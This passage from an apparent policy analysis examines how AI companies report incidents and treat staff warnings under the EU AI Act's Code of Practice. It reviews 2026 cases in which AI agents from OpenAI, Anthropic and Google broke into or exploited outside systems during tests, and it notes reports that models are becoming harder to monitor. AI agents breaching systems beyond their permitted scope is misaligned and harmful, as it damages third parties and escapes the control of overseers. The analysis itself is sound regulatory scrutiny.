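| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | Repeated conflicts with staff who raised ethical or scientific objections, and several dismissals | A former Google Cloud director sued, alleging retaliation |
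| xAI | Yes | None listed | Insiders leaked documents about a project that recorded employees' faces |
| Meta | No | Confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses that the US labour board found illegal | A continuing dispute with a former director whom Meta wants to stop from criticising it |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | No | No known case | No known case |

Most of this has little to do with the Code. Anthropic gave up its clauses a year before the Commission published the final text. The former Google Cloud director resigned in February 2024, and his complaint is about a supervisor's alleged misconduct at work. The xAI employees were worried about what the company would do with recordings of them. None of the cases since summer 2025 involves someone who warned about a systemic risk, the situation Measure 8.3 is meant for.

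A clean record is also hard to interpret. The index lists no disputes at the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, but few people would conclude that their staff find it easier to criticise managers than OpenAI's staff do. A case becomes known only if somebody sues, resigns publicly or talks to a journalist. Legal filtering rarely leads to any of these, because an engineer whose warning a lawyer has watered down will probably complain and go back to work.

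Comparing signatories with Meta doesn't help much in judging the Code's effect either. Meta's record looks worse than Anthropic's, but it already did before either company had to decide whether to sign. A company that already treats its critics well may simply find the Code easier to sign.

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions and announced a new internal framework for reporting such incidents faster, according to Euractiv. The Code's drafters would want this kind of change. However, the announcement came five days after outside researchers had revealed an incident involving OpenAI's agents, and while current and former employees of AI companies were voicing their worries in public. The Code may have contributed to the change, but embarrassment would explain it just as well.

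### What the companies reported, and when

Under the Code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it becomes aware of its model's involvement. Six cases from 2026 give some idea of how this has worked:

| Incident | When it happened | How it came out | Did the company tell the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI then disclosed its agents' role | Yes, by 23 July |
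| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Yes, before the disclosure |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict |
| OpenAI's agents target RubyGems, a software registry | May | Outside researchers, on 11 September | No formal report by 18 September |
| OpenAI's agents access an Australian Medicare portal | June | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September | Unclear |
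| An incident in a Google test | May | Google confirmed it in September after press reports | Unclear |

All six began before the Commission could impose fines, so for most of this period a company that missed a deadline faced no immediate penalty.

#### Hugging Face

The Hugging Face case is the only one with enough public dates to compare with the deadline. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If OpenAI became aware that day, its initial report was due by 25 July. A Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the Commission, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. OpenAI was therefore on time if its notification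 contained what the Code requires of an initial report.

But this depends on when the company became aware. For example, if an engineer had noticed on 14 July that the agents had reached Hugging Face and had told her manager by phone, the report would have been due on 19 July on the strictest reading of the Code, a day before OpenAI made its finding. Nothing in the published dates suggests that this happened, but they don't rule it out, because a company's official finding always comes later than the first suspicion.

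Experts doubt that the Act applied at all, because it generally exempts pre-release tests unless they take place in real-world conditions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that although the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

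According to Swissinfo, the evaluation combined GPT-5.6 Sol with a more advanced model that OpenAI had not yet released. The exclusion for unreleased research models can apply only to the second. If GPT-5.6 Sol contributed to the attack, OpenAI had a duty to report the incident even if the official's broad reading is wrong. This supports the view of Bastians and Herbosch that the incident was reportable. However, a future incident might involve only an unreleased model, and this argument would not apply to it.

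#### Anthropic

Anthropic's incidents went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), but it disclosed them only on 30 July. That delay of about three months didn't necessarily break the deadline, because Anthropic seems to have found the incidents only when it reviewed more than 140,000 test runs after the Hugging Face attack, as Hardwareluxx reports. The public accounts don't give the date of that discovery or the date the Commission heard about it, so it's unclear whether the Commission heard within five days of the discovery.

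The search is some evidence against the filtering view, because a company that wanted above all to avoid creating records would be reluctant to look through 140,000 test runs for incidents it might then have to report. Anthropic may have expected someone else to find the incidents eventually, since the affected organisations had their own logs, but it still did what the Code's drafters would have hoped for. However, its ordinary monitoring had apparently missed three break-ins.

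#### The German wiki and RubyGems

Outsiders discovered both cases. Four security researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a noticeboard. They counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which had also tried to exploit security flaws in the site, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

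It isn't clear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. When journalists asked about it on 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but declined to say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face, or Euractiv may have been working from older information. If reporters in Brussels can't establish whether a report exists, an engineer at OpenAI probably can't either unless somebody tells her.

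In the RubyGems case, outside researchers said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. If OpenAI is right, it had nothing to report. If the agents tried to break in and failed, the incident would probably count as a near miss, and the Code doesn't require companies to report a near miss by itself.

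Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly, since OpenAI reported the worst of the known cases and apparently not the others. This is plausible, and the Act's wording leaves room for a narrow interpretation. If that interpretation is correct, OpenAI's choice would be lawful. But the AI Office cannot tell from a small number of reports alone whether a company is applying a narrow definition in good faith or hiding something.

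#### The Medicare portal and Google

*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny, lists access to a Medicare portal among the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The access took place in June, at least 72 days before the Australian government learned of it. If OpenAI knew in June, it left the government uninformed about its own health-insurance system for a very long time, but it may have acted within days if it only discovered the access while searching old logs in early September.

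The company may not have to tell the AI Office about this incident. The Code's deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches isn't limited to victims in the EU, but an incident at an Australian portal doesn't obviously affect the EU market, which is the Commission official's test. A cautious company would report it anyway, because the same model may be running in Europe.

Even less is clear about Google's test in May. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, named Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies whose agents had caused incidents, according to Punto Informatico. Whether Google had to report depends on which model was involved and what harm followed. Google confirmed the incident about four months later. That delay is a reason to ask when Google learned of the incident, but it doesn't establish the date.

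### Other explanations for late disclosure

Legal filtering could explain some of these delays, but so could several other things, the simplest being that nobody noticed. Virkkunen said in November that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing, as Diário de Notícias reported in *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. When thousands of agents run at once, an unwanted edit to an obscure German wiki is easy to miss, and staff can't report what they haven't seen, even in a company with a good risk culture.

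Other possible explanations also don't involve a lawyer rewording an engineer's warning. Staff may have noticed the incident but judged it minor, or decided that a test of an unreleased model fell outside the Act. Or the company may have kept quiet for a few weeks while it fixed the flaw, so that nobody else could exploit it.

A late disclosure is only weak evidence that a company filters its staff's warnings, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company filters warnings, and that outsiders would be the first to reveal an incident in 60% of cases at a company that filters and in 40% of cases at one that doesn't filter but has poor monitoring. After one such revelation, the observer should raise the estimate to about 39%, which is worth noticing but would be a poor basis for an accusation.

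The evidence that would settle the matter is inside the companies: the first message that mentioned the problem, its date, and the version that reached the people who decide whether to report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showed that an outside investigation is possible when it published one in August 2026 on how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in the Hugging Face attack. An equivalent investigation of how the staff behaved would be more useful for judging Commitment 8, although a company's lawyers would probably oppose it much more strongly.

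### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It has held them since 2025 and planned to continue them after August 2026, using its formal powers where dialogue isn't enough. Those powers include ordering a company to reduce a risk, and restricting or recalling a model. An implementing regulation on model evaluations and proceedings for fines followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It includes rules on how the Commission appoints independent experts and how a company can respond to preliminary findings.

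The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Borak (2026), writing for MLex, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to developers of highly capable models and covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. A second set, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

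The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In mid-October, reports identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The topics Virkkunen listed in October match those of the August requests, so she may have been describing letters the companies already had.

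On 6 November, the Office sent both companies further questions, this time about the incidents themselves. According to Diário de Notícias, it asked how many there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Uuk notes that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a full picture, and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

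Her statement is probably the best available assessment of incident reporting under the Code so far. The duty has had some effect, since the Commission received reports from both companies. But the regulator still had to ask how many incidents there were, which is the most basic information a working reporting system should provide. This may be partly because most of the known cases were borderline under the definition of a serious incident. Virkkunen said that the companies always have to report an incident, which is broader than Article 55 requires.

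The published topics do not include risk culture, whistleblower policies or internal warnings. Companies could describe how staff report problems when they answer the question about changed safety practices, but only if they choose to. It is understandable that a regulator would ask about security before asking whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns, since agents have just broken into other companies' systems.

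The Office also has limited staff. Before it gained its enforcement powers, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Forty people who must also evaluate models and read Model Reports couldn't conduct an inquiry like the one into Commonwealth Bank at every signatory.

The Signatory Taskforce could do some of this work. According to the European Commission, the signatories set up the group to help them apply the Code coherently, and the AI Office chairs it. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the group's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered monitoring after release, systemic risk management, and transparency about web crawling and copyright. Monitoring is relevant to Commitment 9 because it is one way for companies to find incidents.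 But CADE's summary doesn't mention any discussion of how to promote a healthy risk culture or when a company counts as aware of an incident. The meeting took place three days before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so the question of awareness may have seemed less pressing than it does now.

By November, the Commission had not announced any fines over these incidents or any finding that a signatory had broken the Act in them. Virkkunen told ECO that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations remain possible. The civil-society groups behind the open letter to EU leaders want the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market.

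An information request can also change a company's incentives before anyone opens an investigation. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state what information the Commission wants and by when. According to Mondaq, the request must also warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer can leave the engineer's January warning out of an incident report, but it is much harder to leave it out if the Office asks, "On what date did any member of staff first suspect that the safeguard had failed, and what did they write?" The company would then have to produce the ticket, admit that it has none, or risk a fine for an incomplete answer.
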